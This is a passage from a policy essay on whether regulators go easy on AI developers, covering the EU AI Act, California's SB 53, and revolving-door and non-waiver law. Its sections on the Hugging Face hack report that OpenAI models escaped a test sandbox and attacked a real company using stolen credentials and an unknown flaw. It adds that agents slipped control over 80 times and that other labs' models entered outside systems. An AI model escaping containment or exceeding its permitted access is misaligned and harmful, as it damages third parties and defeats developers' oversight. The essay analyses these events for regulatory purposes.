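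An SEC lawyer who hopes for a job at a private law firm could have two opposite incentives. She might go easy on defendants to please the firms that represent them, which the study calls rent seeking. Or she might fight harder, because a firm will pay more for a lawyer who has mastered this kind of case. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

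On average, the second incentive seems to have been stronger. The more often a lawyer's future firm had defended clients against the SEC in these cases, the tougher her own results had been. Each additional case the firm had defended was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. Lawyers who left for firms that did not specialise in SEC cases did not show this pattern, and it held after controlling for education and experience. Both findings make it less likely that the pattern arose only because the best lawyers win more and get better offers.

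There were also some signs of rent seeking. A few outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff.

The study's main limitation for forbearance is that it includes only cases the SEC had already decided to bring. The SEC does not publish the names of companies that it investigated and then left alone, so a lawyer who dropped a case to please a future employer would not appear in the data. deHaan and colleagues checked for this indirectly by comparing heavily publicised cases with the rest. The SEC could hardly have avoided filing charges in the publicised cases, so a lenient lawyer would have had to show leniency in the charges or the settlement. The researchers found no difference between the two groups, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about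 obscure cases, which are the easiest to drop.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had been more critical. Its *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former SEC employees routinely helping companies to counter investigations, soften penalties and win exemptions from federal law. In The New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, POGO investigator Michael Smallberg did not dispute the lawyers study, but objected that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before any case reached litigation. Such contacts are a different route to leniency, because a serving official who wants no new job may still trust a former colleague who phones on behalf of a client. Cox and Thomas's *Revolving Elites* (2019) judged the research on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC to be inconclusive.

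An official's incentive to be tough probably depends on whether outsiders can see the work. An engineer at an AI regulator who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can use the finding to impress employers, including the company that developed the model. An official who reads access logs and decides which breaches to pursue has no comparable work to show, so the SEC result is weaker evidence that she will be tough.

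### Studies of influence on AI policy

Research on AI companies has so far focused on how they influence the writing of rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024 and compared the interviews with press reports and academic work. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. Companies might, for example, argue that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. Officials' deference to people with technical or social status came up in 7, as did influence over the media. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

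The experts said much less about enforcement, probably because nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race, and said regulators had let technology companies break some rules for as long as ten years. The expert attributed this to enforcers not understanding the technology and lacking the capacity to apply old rules to it. By the tests above, this is weakness rather than capture. Companies probably influence enforcers most directly by controlling information. A company that answers an official's questions slowly or incompletely can leave the official unable to establish a breach.

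Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. After they settled their differences by discussion, the final count was 249 instances.

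These counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum's articles and 3 percent of those from Reuters, while the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent respectively. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. The 249 is therefore the number of times two readers, after discussion, recognised something on their list in a news story.

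Some of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside any definition of capture that requires influence over officials. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most frequent category was "elusion of law", which includes companies disregarding privacy, copyright or competition law. Breaking the law is not itself capture, which would begin only if the company then persuaded the regulator to overlook the breach. The list has no separate entry for a regulator's decision not to enforce. In their introduction, Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Trump administration halted or dropped hundreds of enforcement cases against companies, but they did not test what caused those decisions.

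A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This weakens the suspicion that companies overwhelm officials with technical material during rule-making. Companies may still get their way in private meetings, which cannot be studied through public comments.

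None of the three studies used a set of known breaches to examine why a regulator had pursued some and not others. It is reasonable to fear enforcement capture in AI because there are good precedents in other fields, but there is almost no direct measurement of it in AI.

### Experts who change employers

Knowing who now works where may not fill that gap. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It covers, among other things, which companies the law should apply to and how officials should sort incident reports. Its affiliation notes show that one of the writers now works at Anthropic and that an outside adviser now works at OpenAI. Another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

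The companies and their overseer do draw on the same small group of people, but this meets none of Carpenter's three requirements. A critic would have to identify advice in the guide that was bad for the public, show that it had moved towards what Anthropic or OpenAI wanted, and connect the change to the companies. The guide's general recommendations do not look like favours to developers. They include stronger outside evaluation and making sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. According to the notes, all three people did their work before changing jobs, although the notes do not record when they began talking to their new employers.

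The move to the emergency services office may also make California a better regulator, because the state needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked with or near a developer. The affiliations are a good reason to look more closely at particular decisions, and publishing the affiliations makes that possible. If the office later excused one company's late reports against the advice of its own staff, the job history of whoever made the decision would matter much more.

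### Whether strict licensing would help incumbents

Wei and colleagues note that most people who warn of capture in AI policy have Stigler's version in mind. They fear that large developers will welcome strict licences because smaller rivals cannot afford them. The concern is reasonable, since a compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company earning $10 billion but 40 percent from one earning $50 million. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same costs. Some of those who make the accusation also have interests, since a company that wants no regulation can attack any proposal as favouring its rivals.

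Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of regulation to limit competition. One expert thought developers were not yet pursuing this because they had not built a successful business from their products, a reason that is less convincing now. Another argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run already costs a billion dollars. That argument is still reasonable for the largest models, but it is weaker for a licence that also covers cheaper models or companies that adapt another developer's model. SB 53's revenue threshold limits this problem.

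Forbearance can increase incumbents' advantage. A large developer benefits most from a strict rule that the regulator enforces only against others. Large developers can afford better lawyers, and officials are more reluctant to suspend a widely used model. In the bank study, state supervisors were about 30 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, for each standard deviation increase in a bank's size. Agarwal and colleagues could not say whether this was because large banks pay higher fees to state regulators, employ more people or are harder to understand.

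That is another reason to exempt small developers openly if the thirty-day condition is too burdensome for them. A small developer that gave its evaluator twenty days could not count on the leniency a large one had received for the same breach.

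## How far the EU and California have enforced rules on AI developers

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under either the EU AI Act or SB 53. Forbearance could explain this, but so could a shortage of staff, a law that does not cover the developer's conduct, or a case that needs more time. In the EU, the absence of fines seems mostly due to the ordinary lead time before enforcement, though the AI Office is also short of staff. California's record is more mixed. The state sued OpenAI within four months of a serious incident, but it did so under older laws, and it has taken no public action over an alleged breach of SB 53 that a watchdog reported in February.

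### The EU's year without enforcement powers

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Independent experts had drafted a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Commission said in advance that, during that first year, the AI Office would assume good faith from signatories that did not carry out every commitment straight away, and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". From 2 August 2026 the Commission would enforce all the duties with fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

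The Commission gave up little with this promise, since it could not have fined anyone that year anyway. The promise would matter more if the Commission later tried to fine a signatory for its conduct in, say, October 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission could impose such a fine at all. If it tried, the signatory would cite the promise in its defence, and an EU court might give that some weight, because EU courts are more willing to protect reliance on such promises when a case concerns past conduct.

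The Commission's promise of leniency was relatively careful, since it was public, applied only to companies that had signed the code, and had an end date. The US Commerce Department's instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had no conditions or end date. The Commission's promise also gave companies a reason to sign the code. Most of the large developers did, but Meta refused and X signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

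During the year, the AI Office collected information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described its approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies had good reason to welcome this approach. A finding of forbearance depends on whether the AI Office changed its behaviour once it had the power to do so.

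### The first information requests

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within about three weeks of gaining them. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Euractiv and MLex had reported the requests on 26 August, MLex in Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

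According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, how they monitor a model after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The question about access is close to the thirty-day condition, but the Act sets no number of days, so a developer that reported giving evaluators twenty days would not have admitted a breach.

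A second set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv had reported earlier that many companies had published only a sketchy version of the training-data summary the Act requires, or none at all.

These requests, titled "Simple request for information", are a mild form of enforcement. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

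Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This could be innocent, since officials need not formally demand what a company has already handed over. But the same pattern would appear if the companies with the best access to officials got the gentlest treatment. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

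The requests about training data should provide a better test. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, and the Commission already suspects breaches, because it wrote to companies that had not published a summary or had ignored its informal questions. Some of them may not be in breach, since companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. But if a company with a newer model still has no summary next summer, and the Commission has not sent a second request or taken any other step, it will be hard to call that anything but forbearance.

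On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which noted that a request for information does not mean the company has broken the law. No fine, corrective order or finding of a breach had become public by early December.

Three or four months is a short time for the Commission. It issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition in large online platforms, in April 2025, thirteen months after it began investigating Apple and Meta, the two companies fined. At that pace, the first AI Act fine would come no earlier than autumn 2027. A company can use that time to dispute the evidence, and the Commission needs it to prepare a decision that will survive in court. The lack of a fine in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of forbearance.

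### Dialogue before penalties

The AI Office openly prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short explanation for companies, calls the compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". It adds that they would continue, and perhaps intensify, after August 2026. The Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. An official likewise told Soares that the Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

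Ayres and Braithwaite would advise a regulator to start this way. They argue that persuasion works because the firm knows it will face harsher measures if it doesn't cooperate. The AI Office has never used harsher measures, so developers have to guess whether it will. The dialogues are also private. If the Office spent a year discussing the same shortcoming with the same company, the public would only hear the Office describe its relations with industry as constructive.

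Researchers and civil-society groups worried about this before the powers took effect. In a letter to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, they asked the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the rules would be credible only if it imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

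Touzet's point about timing fits the earlier example of how developers learn, in which the first breach that a new regulator ignores lowers their estimate of the chance of enforcement from 0.67 to 0.50, while the ninth lowers it only from 0.18 to 0.17. Early cases matter more because developers have little other evidence. But if the Commission rushed out a weak decision and the EU's courts annulled it, developers would learn from that too, and the next case would be harder to bring. The Commission could reduce this risk by starting with a breach that is easy to prove, such as a missing summary of training data, even if other breaches are much more dangerous.

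### Staff and trade pressure

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, 40 people worked on AI safety across the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). More than 30 companies received requests in August, so the evaluation unit has roughly one person per company. A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford support the Office, but they can't replace full-time staff.

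The think tank Pour Demain considered the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be a large increase, but still far fewer people than any leading developer employs.

A staff shortage would limit some kinds of enforcement much more than others. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work, while checking whether a company has published a training-data summary takes a few minutes. If the Office pursues missing summaries but never evaluates a model, the most likely explanation is a lack of capacity. A shortage would be a poor excuse for failing to pursue missing summaries.

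American trade pressure could make the Commission reluctant to enforce its rules even with enough staff. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office gained its powers a few days later, and the developers it supervises most closely are mostly American.

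There is little sign so far that the threat worked. The Commission had been willing to fine Google, and a month later it sent its first requests for information to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. But these requests carry almost no political risk for the Commission, and a fine would carry much more. Officials can also give in to pressure by delaying a case, and for a year or two the delay would look the same as careful preparation. Internal records might show whether officials had finished a case and were waiting for permission to proceed.

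### A possible gap in the AI Act

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The attack happened about two weeks before those powers began, so the Office could not yet have compelled OpenAI to do anything. By September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems during tests, according to *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026).

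The Act may not cover such an incident. It exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how the Act applies when a test meant to stay contained accidentally reaches real systems. OpenAI could argue that it was doing research in a closed environment. The Commission could reply that the models attacked a real company on the open internet, whatever OpenAI had intended.

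The Commission seems to favour a broad reading. Virkkunen has defended the Act on the ground that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab 48 reported. If the exemption applies, the Commission cannot be faulted for failing to enforce the rules, and legislators would have to close the gap. But the supposed gap will have become an excuse for inaction if the exemption does not apply and the Commission never tests its reading against any developer.

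### The formal delay for high-risk systems

The EU has also postponed a large part of the AI Act, the rules on "high-risk" AI systems such as those employers use to select job applicants. Critics sometimes cite this delay as a failure to enforce the Act. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved the start of these rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

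The EU postponed the high-risk rules by formally amending the law rather than through forbearance, so a company that does not follow them today is not in breach. The postponement also did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Companies may have lobbied for it, and perhaps got more than the public interest justified, but that would be influence over legislation rather than enforcement, in a process that ended in published law.

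National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules once they apply, but many countries were not ready to do so. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which authority would serve as the single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay reflects a lack of capacity, or possibly of interest. If it continues into 2028, some countries will have no one to enforce the binding rules.

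### Alleged breaches of SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. SB 53 makes such frameworks binding and forbids misleading statements about compliance with them.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to reach the "high" level of risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before release. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from tests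 and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's defence has two weak points. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. But OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

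None of this proves a breach. A judge might accept OpenAI's reading, particularly if its engineers had followed it consistently before anyone complained. But courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and it would be odd to treat a company more leniently when it has drafted its own safety duties.

In September the Midas Project also alleged that risk levels were missing for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Such a dispute should be easier to settle than one about the meaning of a sentence, because if a framework commits the developer to rating each model, readers can check the published report for the rating.

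The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over any of these models had become public by early December, ten months after the first complaint. The office may have been gathering evidence, may have decided that OpenAI's reading was reasonable, or may have concluded that a penalty of up to $1 million did not justify a dispute over wording. Only some of these possibilities count as forbearance. Prosecutors have good reasons for keeping investigations secret, including fairness to companies that turn out to be innocent. But if the office never announces when it has closed an investigation, other developers are left to assume either that OpenAI was right or that nobody would check their compliance.

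### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

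OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report an AI system that escaped from a test and attacked a real company, even though this seems like the kind of event a frontier safety law should cover. The statute defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

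Another part of the definition gives the state a stronger argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could argue that agents that broke out of a sandbox and attacked a third party meet that description. OpenAI could reply that escaping through a software flaw is not deception, or that the episode revealed no higher risk of a catastrophe. A court would have to decide with little guidance.

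Narrow reporting duties also keep the state from noticing a pattern. OpenAI later disclosed, during an investigation by the attorney general's office, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count is OpenAI's own and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A broader reporting duty might have revealed these cases earlier, but only the ones OpenAI had noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when the victim told it, days later.

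### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and assuring the public all along that it kept tests under strict control.

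California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one for unfair competition under a general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta did not make a separate claim under SB 53, and neither the caption nor the opening account of the case names it. The state could still bring SB 53 in indirectly, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" business practice.

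Bonta relied on older laws instead of SB 53 partly by choice and partly because of SB 53's gaps. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 might apply if those policies formed part of the company's published framework. But SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the unfair competition and nuisance laws also let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

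The total penalty in California's suit against OpenAI would depend on what a court counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would come to $400,000. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. If a judge counted OpenAI's safety assurances in a similar way, the total could far exceed anything likely under SB 53.

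OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that since the hack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

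Pusateri's complaint of unequal treatment has some basis, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered real systems during tests. But a prosecutor may reasonably start with the company whose case looks worst. The complaint would be more serious if California never looked at the other companies.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is fairly strong evidence against a general policy of leniency towards AI companies in California, because he sued one of the state's most important companies even though the state has a lot to lose. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. State bank supervisors, by contrast, became more lenient when their local economies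 were at risk.

The lawsuit is weaker evidence of how California handles breaches that attract less attention. The Hugging Face hack was world news, and an attorney general who ignored it would have had to explain himself. Only a small group of specialists would notice if he ignored a missing risk level in a safety report. The Midas Project's allegations are therefore a better test of SB 53 than the lawsuit.

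The European Commission has also used a broader law to respond to a scandal over an AI product. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, over sexualised images made with X's Grok tool, as Help Net Security noted. General laws are useful because they can cover events that nobody foresaw when drafting an AI statute, but they also bring old legal uncertainties. In California, for example, it may take years to settle whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance.

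### Driverless-car permits

California has acted much faster against driverless cars, which need a state permit. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise did not show it the footage of the dragging at first, but Cruise disputed this.

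In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep operating on city streets. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI five days after the Waymo decision and 118 days after the company had identified its models as the attackers. Filing a lawsuit does not by itself stop any testing, because Bonta must first persuade a judge. When a company's cars operate under a permit, the regulator can order them off the road right away, and the company has to contest the order while it is in effect.

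A permit also makes it riskier for a company to withhold information. The motor vehicle department could treat Cruise's alleged failure to show the full footage as a reason to suspend its permit. Bonta had no permit to suspend when OpenAI sent what he considered inadequate answers to his subpoenas. He complained about the answers in a lawsuit, and OpenAI continued training and testing models.

The cases differ in other ways that could explain some of the speed. When a car drags a pedestrian, there is a victim, a video and an obvious cause, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face hack had to reconstruct thousands of automated actions. Visible injury can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the incidents behind the freeway ban. Officials could still easily see what had gone wrong in those incidents.

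The power to issue permits does not guarantee strict enforcement. For months in 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. California's utilities commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, still let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services that August. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine a week later, the motor vehicle department asked the company to halve its fleet but left its permits in place. The department did not suspend them until two months later. One can see this as sensible escalation or as forbearance that ended only after a serious injury.

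Other regulators have acted quickly without relying on permits. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models, and the company shut them down within hours. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or recall a model without first suing it, but so far it has sent letters instead. The speed in the Cruise and Waymo cases therefore probably came from the power to issue a binding order without going to court first, and from officials' willingness to use it. A permit is one way to create that power, with the advantage that the company accepts the conditions before it starts operating.

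The Waymo decision also shows that a regulator can make a severe measure easier to use by limiting its scope. California could restrict Waymo's cars on freeways alone, rather than take every car off the road or do nothing. A permit for testing AI models could work similarly. After the Hugging Face hack, the state might have suspended only tests of hacking skills with the safeguards off, until OpenAI showed that its sandbox was secure. This would have barely affected hospitals and banks that use ChatGPT, so officials would have had less reason to hesitate.

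## What non-waiver rules can and cannot protect

A law or agreement can state in advance that the regulator gives up nothing by failing to enforce it. Drafters call this a non-waiver rule, and the same name covers two stricter rules that limit what officials may do. The differences matter for the thirty-day condition:

- A reservation clause provides that past inaction gives up no right to enforce the condition later.
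- A waiver ban forbids the regulator to release any developer from the condition.
- A promise ban forbids officials to assure a developer that they will not pursue a breach.

| Rule | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation clause | The power to enforce after a lenient period | Whether anyone uses the power, and how long they have to sue |
| Waiver ban | The duty, against formal release of one firm | Quiet non-enforcement, and amendment by the legislature |
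| Promise ban | The risk that a later official will enforce | Silence, and legal opinions that there was no breach |

A regulator can obey all three rules and still close every file.

### Reservation clauses in contracts

Reservation clauses come from contract law. When one party commits a serious breach, the other can usually end the contract or carry on with it. A party that carries on despite knowing about the breach may lose the right to end the contract over that breach. A reservation clause is meant to preserve that right, but it can fail.

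*Tele2 v Post Office* (2009) concerned a 2001 agreement under which the Post Office sold prepaid phone cards from Tele2, a Swedish telecoms firm, under the Post Office's own brand. In December 2003 Tele2 failed to provide a guarantee that the contract required. According to the trade magazine Building, nobody disputed that this allowed the Post Office to end the contract, but it waited eleven months to do so. The Post Office relied on a clause under which "delay, neglect or forbearance" in enforcing a provision would not count as a waiver, in the words of the New Law Journal.

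The Court of Appeal ruled for Tele2. The Post Office had kept performing the contract for those eleven months, and Out-Law's *Behaviour trumps 'non-waiver' clauses, says Court of Appeal* explains that this undermined its right to end it. The clause covered delay, but the Post Office had also chosen, through its conduct, to continue the contract. English law normally still lets a party that does this claim damages for the breach.

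English courts are less likely to find that a party has given up a right if it has merely done nothing. Lord Justice Aikens, one of the judges in *Tele2*, held in *Liberty Insurance Pte Ltd and Another v Argo Systems Fze* (2011) that silence and inaction are normally too ambiguous to give up a right. A party also cannot choose to give up a right it does not know it has, according to Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal finds party did not waive its express contractual right to terminate* (2025), although estoppel may still stop it from using the right.

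American courts go further and allow conduct to waive the reservation clause itself. A New York appeal court applied this rule to a lease in *Lee v. Wright* (1985), reasoning that a landlord who knowingly accepts rent without any effort to end the lease has probably chosen to keep the tenant. *The Enforceability of No-Waiver Provisions in Commercial Leases* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2015) describes other New York decisions that distinguish a landlord who passively accepts late rent from one whose active involvement has replaced both sides' original expectations.

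Texas gives a non-waiver clause more weight. In *Shields Limited Partnership v. Bradberry* (Texas Supreme Court, 2017), a landlord had accepted late rent under a lease that said doing so would not waive its rights. The court agreed that a party can waive such a clause, but not by the conduct the clause covers. A footnote in the opinion quotes a leading treatise, under which waiver requires a clear intent to waive both the clause and the underlying duty.

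So a clause that lists particular conduct is safer than a general one. For the thirty-day condition, the clause might provide that renewing a licence, approving a later model or attending a meeting does not change the condition, and that only a published decision signed by the head of the agency can change it.

### How far this applies to a public regulator

A company can give up its contractual rights, even carelessly, but American courts rarely let officials lose a statutory power that way. A reservation clause therefore adds little when the duty is set by statute. It may still help the regulator against a claim of reliance, because a developer that has read the clause will struggle to argue that the regulator's silence misled it.

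The non-waiver clause matters more in an agreement between a regulator and a single company, because American courts generally apply ordinary contract law when a government makes contracts. It also matters for licences that the regulator can vary, because renewing one after a known breach looks more like the Post Office's conduct than a landlord's silence. I don't expect a court to treat a safety condition as casually as a phone-card contract, but a drafter can remove the doubt with one sentence.

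A reservation clause does not normally stop the limitations period from running, either. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty set by statute. If that limit applies to SB 53, the deadline to seek a penalty over the early February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex could fall in February 2027, unless a court started the period later or treated the alleged breach as continuing. The state would have four years to bring a claim under its unfair-competition law.

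### Banning waivers altogether

The Delaney Clause of 1958 is a well-known example in American food law of a duty without a waiver. It barred regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency later tried to allow traces of four pesticides in processed food because it considered the danger negligible. A federal appeals court stopped it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that only Congress could create such an exception. Congress created one in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the clause.

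The ban therefore worked, in that an agency that wanted to be lenient had to leave the decision to elected politicians, who made it publicly. But the rule had also become hard to defend, because chemists could by then detect traces far too small to have been a concern in 1958. A thirty-day condition without waivers would have the same weakness. If a developer urgently needed to release a new version to close a security hole, the regulator could not lawfully excuse it from the wait. The regulator would probably ignore the violation instead, leaving no record of a decision that a formal waiver would have documented.

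### The TikTok letters

The idea of banning promises not to enforce a law goes back to 1689, when Parliament outlawed the English kings' power to suspend laws. In 2025 the US Justice Department tested how far that principle still applies in American law.

In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or a theoretical $850 billion for 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. On 20 January President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days and to tell companies in writing that they had no liability for that period. He extended the pause several times.

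Attorney General Pam Bondi and her acting predecessor wrote to at least ten companies, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, telling each that it had "committed no violation" of the Act and could keep serving TikTok without incurring liability. In April 2025 Bondi added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against the companies over the conduct the letters covered. The letters became public that July, after a software engineer, Tony Tan, had requested them under freedom-of-information law.

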